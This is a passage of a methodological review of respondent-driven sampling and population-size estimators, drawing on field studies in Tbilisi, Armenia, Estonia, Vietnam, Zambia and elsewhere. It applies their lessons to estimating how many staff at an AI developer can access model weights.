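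All of these results concern proportions, but they carry over to the harmonic mean degree in n2 and n3 because it is also an average over respondents. If teams differ in how many insiders their members know, the estimate of this average depends on which teams the chains enter. At a design effect of 5.9, 60 respondents would give about as much precision as a simple random sample of ten. None of these studies measured the corresponding effect for matches, so the full margin of error for a count remains unknown.

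### Why the sample can look more precise than it is

Calculating the margin of error from the sample itself, as researchers normally would, is unreliable in a clustered network. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (Verdery, Mouw and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to the two usual formulas, which both assume that a recruit's characteristics depend on those of the recruiter but not on those of anyone earlier in the chain.

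When people cluster in teams, whom a person recruits can depend on who recruited that person, and the formulas do not account for this. Suppose a survey measures whether insiders work in research or engineering, and only some teams are mixed. If a researcher recruited an engineer, they are probably both in a mixed team, so the engineer's next recruit is more likely than usual to be a researcher.

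Verdery and colleagues built two networks with the same number of people and ties, and the same share of ties between two groups. In samples of 5,000, which could include the same person many times, the design effect was 2.0 in one network and 29.3 in the other. One of the usual formulas gives the same margin of error for both.

They then checked 215 real networks, 115 from schools and 100 from university Facebook data. Every network violated the assumption, yet most of the simulated samples drawn from them passed a test for it, so a researcher with only one sample would usually have seen no warning. The Facebook networks had no obvious bottlenecks, so choosing a well-connected population would not have avoided the problem. Two revised formulas came closer to the true variance but did not remove the bias.

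The school networks averaged 488 members, so they are closer in size to a developer's group of insiders than the populations used to test n2 and n3 are. However, Verdery and colleagues used them only to study proportions. Chen and colleagues tested n1 on 850 people in two communities, but with a random sample. There appears to be no published simulation of n2 or n3 in a clustered population of fewer than 1,000 people.

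How much a larger sample helps depends on how many people each participant recruits. Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, showed that the design effect keeps growing with the sample if there are more than 1/*λ*² recruits per participant, but has a limit if there are fewer. Here *λ* measures how slowly the influence of a chain's starting point fades. It is 0.8 in Goel and Salganik's two groups, so the threshold is about 1.6 recruits per participant.

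If teams have ten people and one coupon in ten goes to a random other team, *λ* is about 0.9 and the threshold is 1.2 recruits per person. The 1.9 recruits in Khan and colleagues' simulations would be well above it. At that rate, quadrupling the sample would reduce the standard error by only about 20%, whereas quadrupling a random sample would halve it. This long-run result doesn't apply exactly to a company, which would run out of insiders first, but it still favours giving out fewer coupons. Goel and Salganik likewise call for practical ways to use fewer than three. The Moscow rate of about 1.1 is below the threshold, but it barely keeps chains going.

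### Estimators that do not compare contacts

Some later estimators don't use codes. They use information that every referral survey collects to detect that the population is running out of people to recruit. *Hidden population size estimation from respondent-driven sampling* (Crawford, Wu and Heimer, 2015) uses the recruitment chains, recruitment times and respondents' degrees to estimate how many of each new recruit's contacts have not yet taken part.

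Suppose there are 200 insiders and each pair has a 6% chance of knowing each other. The first respondent knows about 12 people who have not taken part. Someone who joins after 60 others knows about 0.06 × 139, or 8.3, which is about 30% fewer. The survey does not measure the 6%, but the percentage decline depends on the population size. With 2,000 insiders, the number would fall by only about 3%.

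This reasoning assumes that every pair of people is equally likely to know each other, as in an Erdős–Rényi network. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that researchers consider this a poor model of ordinary social networks. They defend it for stigmatised groups because those groups' networks are largely unknown and because other size estimators with similar assumptions have been useful. The defence is weaker for a company, which is known to be divided into teams. Once nine members of a ten-person team have taken part, the tenth has no teammates left to recruit. This could lead the method to underestimate the number of insiders in the whole company.

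Yauck, Moodie and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating hidden population size from a single respondent-driven sampling survey*, use the same network model but look at how many coupons each participant passes on. They assume that someone who successfully gives out all three knows at least three people who have not taken part, and that someone who gives out only one knows exactly one. The method would therefore count a cautious insider who knows 12 others but recruits nobody as having no contacts left. It can also return an infinite estimate when the number of remaining contacts varies too much between participants. They offer a way to calculate a range of possible sizes when the assumptions fail.

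Both methods would protect respondents better than codes, because nobody has to describe a colleague. But they rely more heavily on the network having no teams, and they have nothing like cross-seed matches to reduce the effect of clustering.

### Detecting clusters from the survey itself

A survey can measure clustering directly with one extra question. In *New Survey Questions and Estimators for Network Clustering with Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, Verdery, Fisher and colleagues (2016) propose asking whether each participant's recruiter knows the person the participant recruited. If the answer is usually yes, the referral chain is probably staying inside a team.

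The clustering estimator combines the answers using a formula designed for random walks on computer networks. It multiplies each answer (one for yes, zero for no) by the participant's degree, averages the results, and divides by the average degree minus one. If everyone knows ten other insiders and 72% of the answers are yes, the estimated clustering is 0.72 × 10/9, or 80%. The estimates remained reasonably accurate in simulations with branching chains, refusals, preferential recruitment and misreported ties. Six field surveys have used questions of this kind.

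*Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations based on respondent-driven sampling* reports less favourable simulation results. Referral samples could substantially distort estimates of how dense and how clustered a network was. When participants preferred to recruit people like themselves, the samples also exaggerated how similar contacts were. Statistical corrections reduced these biases. In a company survey, a high clustering figure would therefore be a reason to distrust n2, but researchers should not use it to calculate an exact correction.

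Other checks can reveal differences between chains. Rudolph and colleagues applied several to their seven studies of rural drug users. A convergence plot shows how an estimate changes as more people join, and a bottleneck plot draws a separate line for each seed's chain. If one chain settles at 80% researchers and another at 20%, they are probably in different parts of the company. Recruitment homophily is the number of recruits who share a characteristic with their recruiter, divided by the number expected by chance. If 40 of 55 recruits came from their recruiter's department and 20 were expected by chance, the ratio would be 2. A ratio close to 1 would mean coupons moved freely between departments.

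These checks can reveal a division only if the survey has reached both sides of it. If all the seeds were in one department, the chains could agree closely and the plots could settle early, as they would if the survey had covered the whole company. Researchers would have to compare the respondents' departments with outside information, such as an organisation chart or job advertisements, and recruit a new seed in any department that might have weight access but had no respondents.

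## Field studies that estimated hidden populations from referrals

Field researchers, unlike those who run simulations, rarely know the true size of the population they study, because nobody has counted it. Their studies can still show whether recruitment chains keep going and how closely several methods agree on the size of the same population. In Tbilisi, Georgia, the highest of ten estimates was 23 times the lowest.

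### Coded matching in New York and Tbilisi

The New York methamphetamine study's estimate of 12,229 people had a range of 8,235 to 23,750. The range is wide because only about five of the study's 11 matches were likely to be genuine. One more genuine match would have lowered the estimate to about 10,200, and one fewer would have raised it to about 15,300.

Even the published range may be too narrow. If genuine and false matches both vary by chance, a total of 11 matches typically varies by √11, or about 3.3. Adding 3.3 to the five genuine matches gives a population of about 7,400, and subtracting it gives about 36,000. The researchers thought the method probably needed a larger sample than the 132 people they interviewed.

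Sulaberidze and colleagues used coded matching in 2014 to estimate the number of men who have sex with men in Tbilisi. They recruited 210 men, starting from ten seeds, and asked each to pick up to five contacts at random from his phone. Their formula was the same as n1, which is meant for random samples and tends to give low estimates for referral samples. Khan and colleagues' n2 and n3 estimators came later. The formula gave an estimate of 4,385 men, with an interval of 3,115 to 5,654. An interval that wide implies about 35 matches, all treated as independent.

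The team also applied nine other methods, using the same referral survey and a household survey of 1,015 adults.

| Method | Estimate | Stated interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known count: bracelets handed out | 988 | 607–2,648 |
| Known count: users of a health service | 1,980 | 1,116–8,759 |
| Successive sampling | 2,665 | 344–9,417 |
| Known count: Gayromeo website | 3,201 | 2,029–7,589 |
| Coded matching | 4,385 | 3,115–5,654 |
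| Network scale-up | 5,816 | 4,972–6,859 |
| Known count: Mamba website | 5,881 | 3,372–22,961 |
| Known count: Grindr app | 9,636 | 5,701–31,097 |
| Respondents' own guesses | 15,000 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Known count: Hornet app | 22,859 | 11,362–22,859 |

The known-count estimates are fragile when few respondents used the service or received the object. The researchers counted 162 Hornet users, and a weighted 0.7% of respondents said they used the app, equivalent to one or two men in a sample of 210.

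The count of recipients can also be uncertain. The paper reports that outreach workers distributed 500 bracelets, but its calculation uses 96. If 500 men had received one, the estimate would have been about 5,150 instead of 988.

Sulaberidze and colleagues combined the ten estimates by taking their median, 5,100. Their interval, 3,243 to 9,088, runs from the median of the ten lower limits to the median of the ten upper limits, so it is not a margin of error in the usual sense. Only three of the ten estimates fall inside it.

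### Asking the whole workforce

The network scale-up method surveys the general population instead of the hidden one. Kim and Handcock give a simple example in *Population Size Estimation Using Multiple Respondent-Driven Sampling Surveys*. If someone in a city of one million knows 200 people, and two of them are men who have sex with men, the estimate is that such men make up about 1% of the city, or 10,000 people. A real survey averages over many respondents.

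Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers estimate it by asking how many people they know in groups of known size. If a city of one million has 10,000 people called Joe and a respondent knows two of them, the respondent probably knows about 200 people. In Tbilisi, researchers started with 24 such groups, dropped those that gave inconsistent results, and estimated that residents knew 355 people on average.

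The method has two well-known biases. People may not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group, and members may have more or fewer acquaintances than everyone else. The referral survey in Tbilisi measured both. Only 26% of the men's acquaintances knew they belonged to the group, so correcting for the first bias multiplies the raw estimate by 3.83. The men also appeared to know 6.7 times as many people as other residents did, so correcting for the second divides the estimate by 6.7. That ratio would mean each man had more than 2,000 acquaintances, which seems high. An error in either correction could easily be larger than the stated interval, which was the narrowest of the ten relative to the size of the estimate.

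Network scale-up might suit a company that has a staff list but no record of who can access the weights. Suppose 224 of its 3,000 employees have access, and it interviews a random sample of staff who each know 100 colleagues on average. If they always knew which colleagues had access, they would report about 7.5 each, or 7.5% of the colleagues they know, and 7.5% of 3,000 is about 224. If they knew about only 40% of the colleagues with access, they would report about three each, and the estimate would fall to about 90.

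To correct for this, the developer would have to ask some insiders how many of their colleagues know about their access. Employees can also overcount, for example if they assume that everyone in the infrastructure department can read the weights. A sample drawn from the developer's staff list would not represent the people at its partners.

The method has advantages for this population. Nobody has to admit to having access or approach a colleague with a coupon, and respondents give numbers instead of codes, so the data contain no list of insiders. Teams also bias the results less than they would in a referral survey, because the company chooses respondents at random.

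### A fall in degree as recruitment continues

Successive sampling population size estimation (SS-PSE) uses only the respondents' degrees and the order in which they take part. Handcock, Gile and Mar (2012), in *Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, adapted it from a method for estimating the number of oil fields. Explorers tend to find the largest fields first, so if new discoveries are getting smaller, that suggests few fields remain.

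Coupons tend to reach well-connected people first. Suppose three quarters of the insiders know six others and one quarter know 18. The first respondent will know 12 others on average. If there are 200 insiders, that average falls to about 10.5 for the next respondent after 60 people have taken part, because many of the well-connected insiders are already in the sample. With 2,000 insiders, it falls only to 11.9.

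With 200 insiders, the first 20 respondents would have an average degree of about 11.8 and the last 20 about 10.8. Sixty respondents would rarely be enough to detect that difference, because chance alone would typically change it by about 1.9.

SS-PSE therefore relies heavily on a prior, the researchers' judgement before the analysis of how likely each population size is. The survey data adjust this prior, but if the degrees contain little information, the result stays close to it.

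*Estimating hidden population size* (2014), the published version of the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Even when half the simulated population took part (500 of 1,000 people), a prior with a mean of 1,000 gave an average estimate of 1,244, and a prior with a mean of 2,000 gave 1,897. When the population was 555, a prior mean of twice that size gave 618.

The same paper tested SS-PSE on the friendship network of an American high school with 1,249 students, simulating recruitment from 12 seeds with two coupons per participant. A flat prior, which treats all sizes in a range as equally likely, gave a most likely size of 1,122 and a 95% interval of 806 to 2,914. A prior with a median of 2,000 gave an interval of 821 to 2,519. Both intervals contain the true size, even though friendships between grades were nearly six times less common than they would have been by chance. However,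 four large grades are easier to sample than 20 small teams of staff, and no student in the simulation refused a coupon.

SS-PSE did less well in Armenia. *Population Size Estimations Among Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling Surveys* (McLaughlin, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) applied a version that allows for misreported degrees to 15 datasets from surveys of sex workers, men who have sex with men, and people who inject drugs in three cities. The researchers compared each estimate with the lowest and highest figures that local experts thought possible. They rated four estimates great, two good, three okay and six bad.

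These ratings compare the method with expert opinion, since nobody knew the true population sizes. The comparison is not fully independent, because the method used the experts' median as its prior. Some of the bad ratings may reflect poor expert figures. The experts disagreed so much about the number of men who have sex with men that none of the five estimates for that group could have earned the top rating.

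Repeated surveys in the capital, Yerevan, give stronger evidence of a problem. The experts believed the number of sex workers had stayed about the same from 2012 to 2016, and the researchers used the same prior each time. The estimates were 3,734 in 2012, 445 in 2014 and 2,090 in 2016. The 90% interval for 2014 was 397 to 542, which excludes both other estimates.

McLaughlin and colleagues recommend plotting degree against the date of enrolment. A decline suggests that the population is running out, while a flat line suggests that the sample is a small share of it. A rise suggests that recruitment is not working as the method assumes. Degrees rose among men who have sex with men in the city of Vanadzor, where the estimate was 666 and the experts' highest figure was 339. A company survey could easily produce a rise if senior staff, who know many insiders, held off until they saw whether the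 first participants got into trouble.

The smaller Armenian populations were about as large as a developer's group of insiders might be. In Gyumri and Vanadzor, where the researchers aimed for 100 respondents, they estimated that there were 171 sex workers (90% interval 126 to 340) and 205 (133 to 551), respectively. Even if the model were right, a survey of that size could not reliably distinguish 150 insiders from 300.

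### Adding the timing of recruitment

Crawford and colleagues' model requires an estimate of how many of each new respondent's contacts have already taken part. The recruitment chain shows only who recruited the respondent and whom the respondent recruited, so the model uses the timing of recruitment to help estimate the rest.

It assumes that every tie between someone with a coupon and someone who has not yet taken part has the same chance of producing a recruit each day. If that chance is 1%, 200 such ties bring in about two people a day, and 50 bring in one every two days. A slowdown therefore suggests that most of the coupon holders' contacts have already taken part. In a company, recruitment might also slow because of a product launch or a warning from the security team.

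Crawford and colleagues applied the model to a survey of 813 people who inject drugs in St Petersburg. The most likely population size ranged from about 54,000 to 170,000, depending on the prior for how likely two members of the population were to know each other. An earlier study, based partly on HIV testing, had estimated 83,118. The new estimates were broadly compatible with that figure, but the researchers had used it to choose their priors, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

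SS-PSE estimated a population of only 1,000 to 4,000 from the same survey, although health authorities had recorded at least 30,000 HIV cases among people who inject drugs. The respondents' degrees had not fallen during the survey, which by the method's logic should have implied a large population. When the software smoothed the reported degrees first, the estimates rose to between 20,000 and 100,000.

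*Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies to estimate the number of people* (Wu, Crawford and colleagues, 2017) compared three methods on a single 2012 survey in the Kohtla-Järve region of Estonia, which recruited 600 people who inject drugs, starting from six seeds. Yauck and colleagues later applied their own method to the same survey.

| Method | Estimate | Stated interval |
|---|---|---|
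| Known count: people receiving HIV treatment | 654 | 509–804 |
| Number of coupons passed on (Yauck and colleagues) | 744 | 710–779 |
| SS-PSE, six versions | 801–1,546 | 600–2,489 overall |
| Recruitment timing and degrees (Crawford and colleagues), eight priors | 1,911–2,218 | 1,655–2,739 overall |

The unweighted known-count estimate was 532, which is impossible because 600 people took part. The SS-PSE estimate again depended on the prior. In one version, raising a flat prior's maximum population size from 1,500 to 2,500 increased the estimate from 1,104 to 1,546.

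The clearest disagreement is between the other two methods, whose intervals are far apart even though both use the same network model and the same respondents. An important difference is how they treat participants who recruit few people. About 61% of the Estonian participants recruited nobody, although the average participant knew 17 others. Yauck and colleagues' method treats these participants as having no contacts left to recruit, which makes it look as if the survey had already reached nearly the whole population.

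### Population sizes that fit the same sample

Yauck and colleagues also estimated the population size without that assumption. A participant who knows 17 people and recruits none might have had no eligible contacts left, or as many as 16 if only the recruiter had already taken part. A computer program searches possible combinations of these numbers for all the participants and finds the smallest and largest population estimates they allow, called identification bounds.

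For Estonia, the bounds were 623 and 2,204, while the confidence interval was 710 to 779. The bounds and the confidence interval differed more in a survey of 1,179 gay and bisexual men and other men who have sex with men in Montréal. The estimate was 6,683, with a confidence interval of 6,340 to 7,044 and bounds of 3,969 and 62,658.

The confidence interval shows how much estimates would vary between repeated surveys if the assumptions were true. The bounds show which population sizes are compatible with this one survey if participants may keep coupons they could have passed on. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but may not narrow the bounds. Montréal's bounds were much wider than Estonia's, even though it had nearly twice as many respondents. The bounds still assume a network without teams, so they could be too narrow for a company.

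Checking whether participants broke the coupon rule doesn't solve the problem, because the check works mainly for the earliest participants. A violation is clear only when a participant has more contacts than the number of people who have already joined. Someone who knows 17 people and arrives after 100 others could, in principle, have no contacts left to recruit. In Estonia, Yauck and colleagues found only three clear violations among 600 people and concluded that the figure of 744 was probably sound, but so low a count is weak evidence that the others followed the rule.

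Reluctance has a large effect in their simulations. When a quarter of recruiters could not recruit half of their remaining contacts, the estimates were 20% too low on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true size only 10% of the time. Many insiders at an AI company might refuse a coupon, so a single survey could produce a precise but badly wrong estimate.

### Two surveys of the same population

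Kim and Handcock point out that a second survey provides information that a single one lacks. For *Estimated population size of the people who inject drugs in Thai Nguyen*, Nguyen, De and colleagues (2022) ran two referral surveys in five districts of Thai Nguyen province, Vietnam, in 2019. The first recruited 783 people. Three weeks after it ended, the second, with new seeds, recruited 781. The researchers used codes made from fingerprints to identify people who took part in both.

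In the Phu Luong district, each survey had 130 participants, and 79 people took part in both, so the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives a population of 130 × 130 / 79, or 214. In the Dai Tu district, only 12 people took part in both surveys, and the same formula gives 1,408. Weighting by the chance of recruitment barely changed the Phu Luong estimate but raised the Dai Tu estimate to 1,914, with an interval of 1,120 to 4,452. The overall estimate for the five districts was 5,396, with an interval of 4,011 to 9,100.

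SS-PSE estimated 5,580 from the first survey and 4,793 from the second, similar to the capture–recapture totals. But Nguyen and colleagues had based the SS-PSE priors on the capture–recapture results, so the agreement is weak evidence that either method was right. The Tbilisi researchers likewise used their network scale-up estimate as a prior for SS-PSE, though their final estimates differed by a factor of two.

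The large overlap in Phu Luong could mean that the district had few people who inject drugs, or that the same sociable or willing people took part each time. Using new seeds doesn't rule out the second explanation, because chains from different seeds can lead to the same people.

Parmley, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Population Size of People Who Inject Drugs in 3 Cities*, show how serious this problem can be. In three Zambian cities, volunteers gave bracelets to people who inject drugs, and a week later handed out bracelets of a different colour. A referral survey followed. In Lusaka, 548 people accepted the first bracelet and 597 the second, of whom 209 said they had also received the first. The simple formula gives a population of about 1,565.

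The two rounds together had reached 936 different people, but only 18 of the 349 participants in the referral survey said they had received a bracelet. Treating the two rounds as one sample and the referral survey as the other gives an estimate of 936 × 349 / 18, or about 18,100. The first estimate was probably too low because the volunteers had visited similar places, such as bars and streets, in both rounds. In a third city, Ndola, the same comparison lowered the estimate from about 4,200 to 2,900, so the error can go in either direction.

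SS-PSE's estimates were too low in Livingstone, the remaining city. It estimated that 450 people there inject drugs, or 360 after correcting for misreported degrees. The researchers had contacted more than 800 different people who inject drugs in the city, and had set the prior at 800 for that reason. The 95% interval for the lower estimate was 290 to 530, entirely below the known minimum of 800.

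The Zambian results suggest that a company's two samples should reach people in different ways. For example, a referral survey could follow a training course for staff with authorised access, rather than another referral survey that began with the same teams. If the company ran two referral surveys, it would not need fingerprints or codes, because Kim and Handcock's method only requires asking respondents in the second survey whether they took part in the first. But respondents would have to answer truthfully, and the list of insiders could change in the meantime. Kim and Handcock cite a review in which referral surveys took nine weeks on average.

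### When recruitment stalls

All these estimates depend on participants recruiting others, which participants sometimes don't do. For *Whither RDS?* (2010), Hathaway, Hyshka and colleagues tried to recruit 40 regular marijuana users and ten tobacco users in each of four Canadian cities. They wanted adults who had stable housing and were working or studying, and they expected these people to be fairly willing to talk because marijuana had become more socially accepted.

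Recruitment began in July and August 2008 with people the researchers could reach through their social networks. Each participant received $20 and could earn entries in a draw for a $500 gift certificate by referring up to three others. After several months, Toronto had 18 participants and each of the other cities had fewer than ten.

The researchers then added new seeds, removed the limit on referrals and, in some cities, advertised with posters or a website. They reached their targets, but referrals brought in only seven of the 49 participants in Halifax and 12 in Vancouver. Few chains in Montréal or Toronto produced more than one further referral. Recruiting was more work than participants had expected, and many had full-time jobs that made interviews hard to schedule. Email reminders helped little.

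Hathaway and colleagues did not try to estimate a population size. Coupon-based methods would have had few referrals to analyze, because most respondents in Halifax and Vancouver came through the researchers' own efforts, such as posters. Coded matching could still compare respondents' contacts. In Estonia, six seeds led to 600 participants within about three months. The Canadian participants resemble AI company staff more closely in having jobs and limited time, and staff with weight access would also have stronger reasons to refuse.

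### Disagreement between methods and checks against known counts

If the stated intervals captured all the uncertainty, estimates of the same population would usually differ by no more than those intervals imply. The table compares the highest and lowest estimates in each place with the narrowest interval any method gave. Each ratio is the higher number divided by the lower one.

| Place | Lowest and highest estimates | Ratio | Narrowest interval | Ratio |
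|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | 988–22,859 | 23 | 4,972–6,859 | 1.4 |
| Kohtla-Järve | 654–2,218 | 3.4 | 710–779 | 1.1 |
| Thai Nguyen, five districts | 4,793–5,580 | 1.2 | 4,011–9,100 | 2.3 |
| Livingstone | 360–2,620 | 7.3 | 290–530 | 1.8 |
| Lusaka | 1,510–4,350 | 2.9 | 1,030–2,070 | 2.0 |
| Ndola | 760–4,030 | 5.3 | 2,820–3,930 | 1.4 |

Thai Nguyen is the only place where the estimates differed by less than the width of the narrowest interval, and there the prior for one method came from the other. Elsewhere, a reader who saw only the estimate with the narrowest interval would have been far too confident. The narrow interval in Livingstone was impossible, so a narrow interval was not a sign of accuracy.

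Averaging the methods doesn't remove the problem. Parmley and colleagues combined two estimates for each city, weighting each by their confidence in the method. For Livingstone, this gave 1,200, with an interval of 900 to 1,900. The result is more plausible than 360, but it depends partly on an estimate the researchers already knew was too low.

None of the field surveys had a known total to check its estimate against. The total was known only for the American high school, where recruitment was simulated. At best, the field surveys had a minimum, such as the number of people interviewed in Kohtla-Järve, the number contacted in Livingstone or the number of HIV cases recorded in St Petersburg. An estimate below the minimum is too low, but one above it may still be wrong.

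A developer could run a better test than any of these researchers could, because it already has complete lists of some groups of staff. It could survey the people on an on-call rota about one another, using the same coupons and questions, and compare the estimate with the number of people on the rota. This would test the method on real teams, in which some people refuse to take part. Counting insiders would still be harder, because staff have little reason to hide that they or their colleagues are on call.

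## Evidence on reluctance to take part and to report colleagues

Staff have more to fear from questions about model weights than about an on-call rota, so some insiders may refuse to take part. Those who do take part may leave colleagues out, give false codes or not know who has access. The estimate could be far too low, far too high or almost unaffected, depending on which of these is most common.

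### Omitted colleagues and false codes

In the example that gave an estimate of 224 insiders, 60 respondents reported 610 free ends. Of these, 200 pointed to other respondents and 410 to insiders who had not taken part. Multiplying the degree correction (11/9) by the sample size (60) gives 73.3, so n2 is 73.3 × 610/200. The table keeps the degree correction fixed and changes only the reports.

| What respondents do | Free ends | Matches | Estimate |
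|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone correctly | 610 | 200 | 224 |
| Leave out 30% of colleagues at random | 427 | 140 | 224 |
| Leave out half of the colleagues who are not in the sample | 405 | 200 | 149 |
| Leave out half of the colleagues who are in the sample | 510 | 100 | 374 |
| Give false codes for 30% of the colleagues who are in the sample | 610 | 140 | 320 |
| Add 100 invented colleagues | 710 | 200 | 260 |

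Random omissions, like randomly forgotten contacts, leave the estimate unchanged, and its typical sampling error rises only from 10% to about 11%. If respondents report a share *a* of the colleagues who take part and a share *b* of those who don't, the general result is

n2 = 73.3 × (1 + 2.05 × *b*/*a*)

where 2.05 is 410/200. Only the ratio of *b* to *a* matters. It would fall below one if respondents protected colleagues who had turned down a coupon, and rise above one if participants agreed not to report each other.

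A false code does more harm than a random omission because it still counts as a free end but cannot match. If a share *f* of the codes that would otherwise match is false, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Respondents can cause the same error by giving a false code for themselves. If 18 of the 60 did so, nobody's report of those 18 would match, and the estimate would again be about 320. If respondents instead left out half of the non-participants and gave false codes for 30% of the participants, the two errors would happen to nearly cancel, and the estimate would be 212, close to the true number.

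Researchers could measure how often people give false codes by using the 55 recruitment ties that n2 otherwise excludes. The coupons show who recruited whom, so each recruit could give a code for their recruiter, and the researchers could compare it with the code the recruiter gave for themselves. If 30% of the codes didn't match, the standard error would be about six percentage points. False codes could be more common for other colleagues, since people have little reason to hide someone who has already taken part.

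Cautious answers can also distort the degree correction. The harmonic mean uses one divided by each respondent's degree, so a single answer of zero makes it unusable. Researchers can reject a zero, because anyone with a coupon should know the person who handed it over, but an answer of one can still inflate the estimate. If one respondent who knows 18 insiders reports only one, the estimate rises from 224 to 249, even if the share of matches stays the same. If five do so, it rises to 333. Asking for the number of colleagues separately from their codes should help, because a number does not identify anyone.

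### Refusals and the insiders they hide

Comparing contacts has an advantage over taking two samples, because respondents can report colleagues who never take part. Suppose half of the 224 insiders would refuse any coupon but know the same mix of people as everyone else. Comparing contacts would still give an estimate of 224, whereas applying the Lincoln–Petersen formula to two surveys would give only 112, the number of insiders willing to take part.

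This advantage shrinks if willing people mostly know each other. If three quarters of a willing person's contacts are also willing, instead of half, the number of matches rises from 200 to 300 and the estimate falls to 149. If willing people know only each other, the estimate falls to 112. A whole team may also refuse, perhaps because its manager tells everyone to ignore the survey. If a quarter of the insiders are in such teams and nobody outside those teams knows them, the survey can count at most the other 168, as with the sealed teams that no seed reached.

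The Ugandan survey of male household heads gives unusually direct evidence about who refuses, because the researchers had a census of the population. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling: Determinants of Recruitment and a Method to Improve Point Estimation*, compared all 2,402 men with the 927 who took part. Recruiters who returned to collect their rewards also told the researchers whom they had offered coupons. The researchers identified 656 men this way, and 77% of them had taken part.

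The true acceptance rate was probably lower, because the researchers missed many failed attempts. Nearly all the recruiters who had brought in three men returned for this second interview, but only 11% of those who had brought in nobody did.

Participants received goods worth about $1, such as soap or school notebooks. Among men known to have received an offer, 85% of the poorest group took part, compared with 69% of the best-off. The gap was larger by earlier participation: the referral survey reached 53% of men who had taken part in the latest round of the researchers' regular population survey, but only 21% of men who had not. Recruiters were less likely to approach men who had missed the earlier survey, and those men were less likely to come if they received a coupon. Some may have been away both times. But if insiders at an AI company also avoided offering coupons to reluctant colleagues,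 the referral chains would stay among willing people and the estimate would be too low.

McCreesh and colleagues tried to correct for refusals by comparing the men who received offers with those who took part, then giving more weight to participants from groups that often refused. This reduced the typical error in estimates of wealth by 38%, but the error for age by only 2%, since younger men were underrepresented mainly because recruiters rarely approached them. A company survey that used this correction would have to ask participants to describe colleagues who had refused, which those colleagues might resent.

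Few surveys check whom participants choose to recruit. The systematic review *Hepatitis C bio-behavioural surveys in people who inject drugs* covered 27 studies. Eight had difficulty recruiting women, but only three of the 27 measured whether recruits resembled their recruiters.

### Coupon returns and the effect of arrests

The share of coupons returned varies greatly between surveys. *Implementation of respondent driven sampling in Nairobi, Kenya* describes a family-planning survey of young people in which recruits returned 83% of 1,674 coupons, and everyone who was eligible agreed to take part. *Potential and Challenges in Collecting Social and Behavioral Data* reports on a study of adolescents' attitudes to alcohol in which only two participants contacted the researchers because of a coupon. Many of those supposed to recruit others had not tried. Some had forgotten or lost their coupons,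 and others thought their friends would be too busy or uninterested.

A low return rate therefore does not show how many people refused. A high consent rate at the interview can also be misleading, because people who are afraid can stay away. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* (Hladik, Barker and colleagues, 2012) reports no refusals among the recruits it analysed, although homosexuality was illegal in Uganda and recruitment nearly collapsed.

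The Kampala survey began in May 2008. In June, police arrested three local activists at an international HIV meeting, and recruitment slowed until August. After more arrests in September, recruitment slowed again and did not recover, even though the researchers added seeds and raised the number of coupons per person from two to as many as six. They issued 1,706 coupons, got 455 back, and ended with 300 eligible participants instead of the planned 600. At an AI company, a warning from the security team could slow recruitment in a similar way, and it could reach every potential recruit on the same day.

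To protect participants, the researchers collected no names and surveyed four other groups from the same office, so that visiting it did not reveal which group someone belonged to. A survey at an AI company could also study several groups of staff at once, so that holding a coupon would not show that someone could read the weights.

Payments may not overcome reluctance among well-paid people. In the Canadian marijuana study, where recruitment stalled without any arrests, Hathaway and colleagues suggested that participants' lack of financial need and the inconvenience of coupons had greatly hindered referrals. They also cited lack of time, lack of interest and a need to be discreet as possible reasons. Employment alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since 88% of the men whom Wirtz and colleagues surveyed in Moscow worked full- or part-time, and one referral chain there lasted 31 waves.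 But just over half of the Moscow participants had low incomes, whereas about half of the marijuana users in Toronto had household incomes above $50,000.

Ethics boards may limit larger payments. One board in the Canadian study objected to increasing the reward for successful recruitment because it considered the increase coercive. Another worried that the project's title, printed on the referral card, could harm a participant if the wrong person saw it. A card that mentioned access to model weights would raise the same concern.

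### What insiders know about one another

Honest respondents can report only the access they know about. In Tbilisi, only 26% of acquaintances knew that a man belonged to the surveyed group. Insiders who work together would probably know about a larger share of their colleagues' access. If the gaps in their knowledge were random, they would not change the estimate.

The survey could make the gaps in respondents' knowledge less random, because coupons reveal who has access. Suppose respondents know about 90% of the colleagues who take part but only 60% of those who don't. The estimate then falls from 224 to 174, even though everyone tries to answer correctly. The survey could reduce this error by asking respondents which colleagues they knew to have access on a date before recruitment began, if they could remember when they found out.

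People can also be wrong about their own status. Half of the Kampala participants who tested positive for HIV had thought they were negative, and most of the others said they did not know. Staff can likewise be unaware of their permissions. An engineer who inherited access from an on-call group might turn down a coupon, thinking it was for somebody else. If colleagues didn't know either, the engineer would appear in neither the sample nor the reported contacts, and the estimate would cover only people with known access.

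The Ugandan data also show how often researchers fail to identify a person from a description. Recruiters reported 1,253 coupon offers, giving each man's name, village, tribe, religion and age. McCreesh and colleagues identified the man in 847 cases (68%), using a database of men seen in the area. If a company survey failed to link 32% of reports about participants, its estimate would rise from 224 to about 331. Some of the unidentified Ugandans may have lived outside the area, so the 32% may overstate how often identification fails.

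Of the 847 identified cases, 77 (9%) involved men outside the target population. If 9% of the colleagues reported in a company survey also lacked access, the estimate would be about 246.

### Questions that hide individual answers

Researchers sometimes use randomised response to encourage honesty. Each respondent privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one answer yes, those who roll a six answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. A manager who saw a yes could not tell whether it was true, but researchers can still estimate how many people would truthfully answer yes because they know how often the die determines each answer.

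Suppose 224 of a company's 3,000 employees have access and researchers question a random sample of 300. About 21.6% of the answers should be yes, with 16.7% coming from the die and about 5% from truthful insiders. Subtracting the 16.7% and multiplying by 1.5 gives about 7.5% of the workforce, or 224 people.

Randomised response protects privacy but makes the estimate much less precise. The typical sampling error is about 105 people, compared with 45 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With a sample of 300, randomised response gives the smaller overall error only once nearly half of the insiders would deny their access when asked directly. The method also works only if respondents follow the instructions, and some may be unwilling to say yes even when the die requires it.

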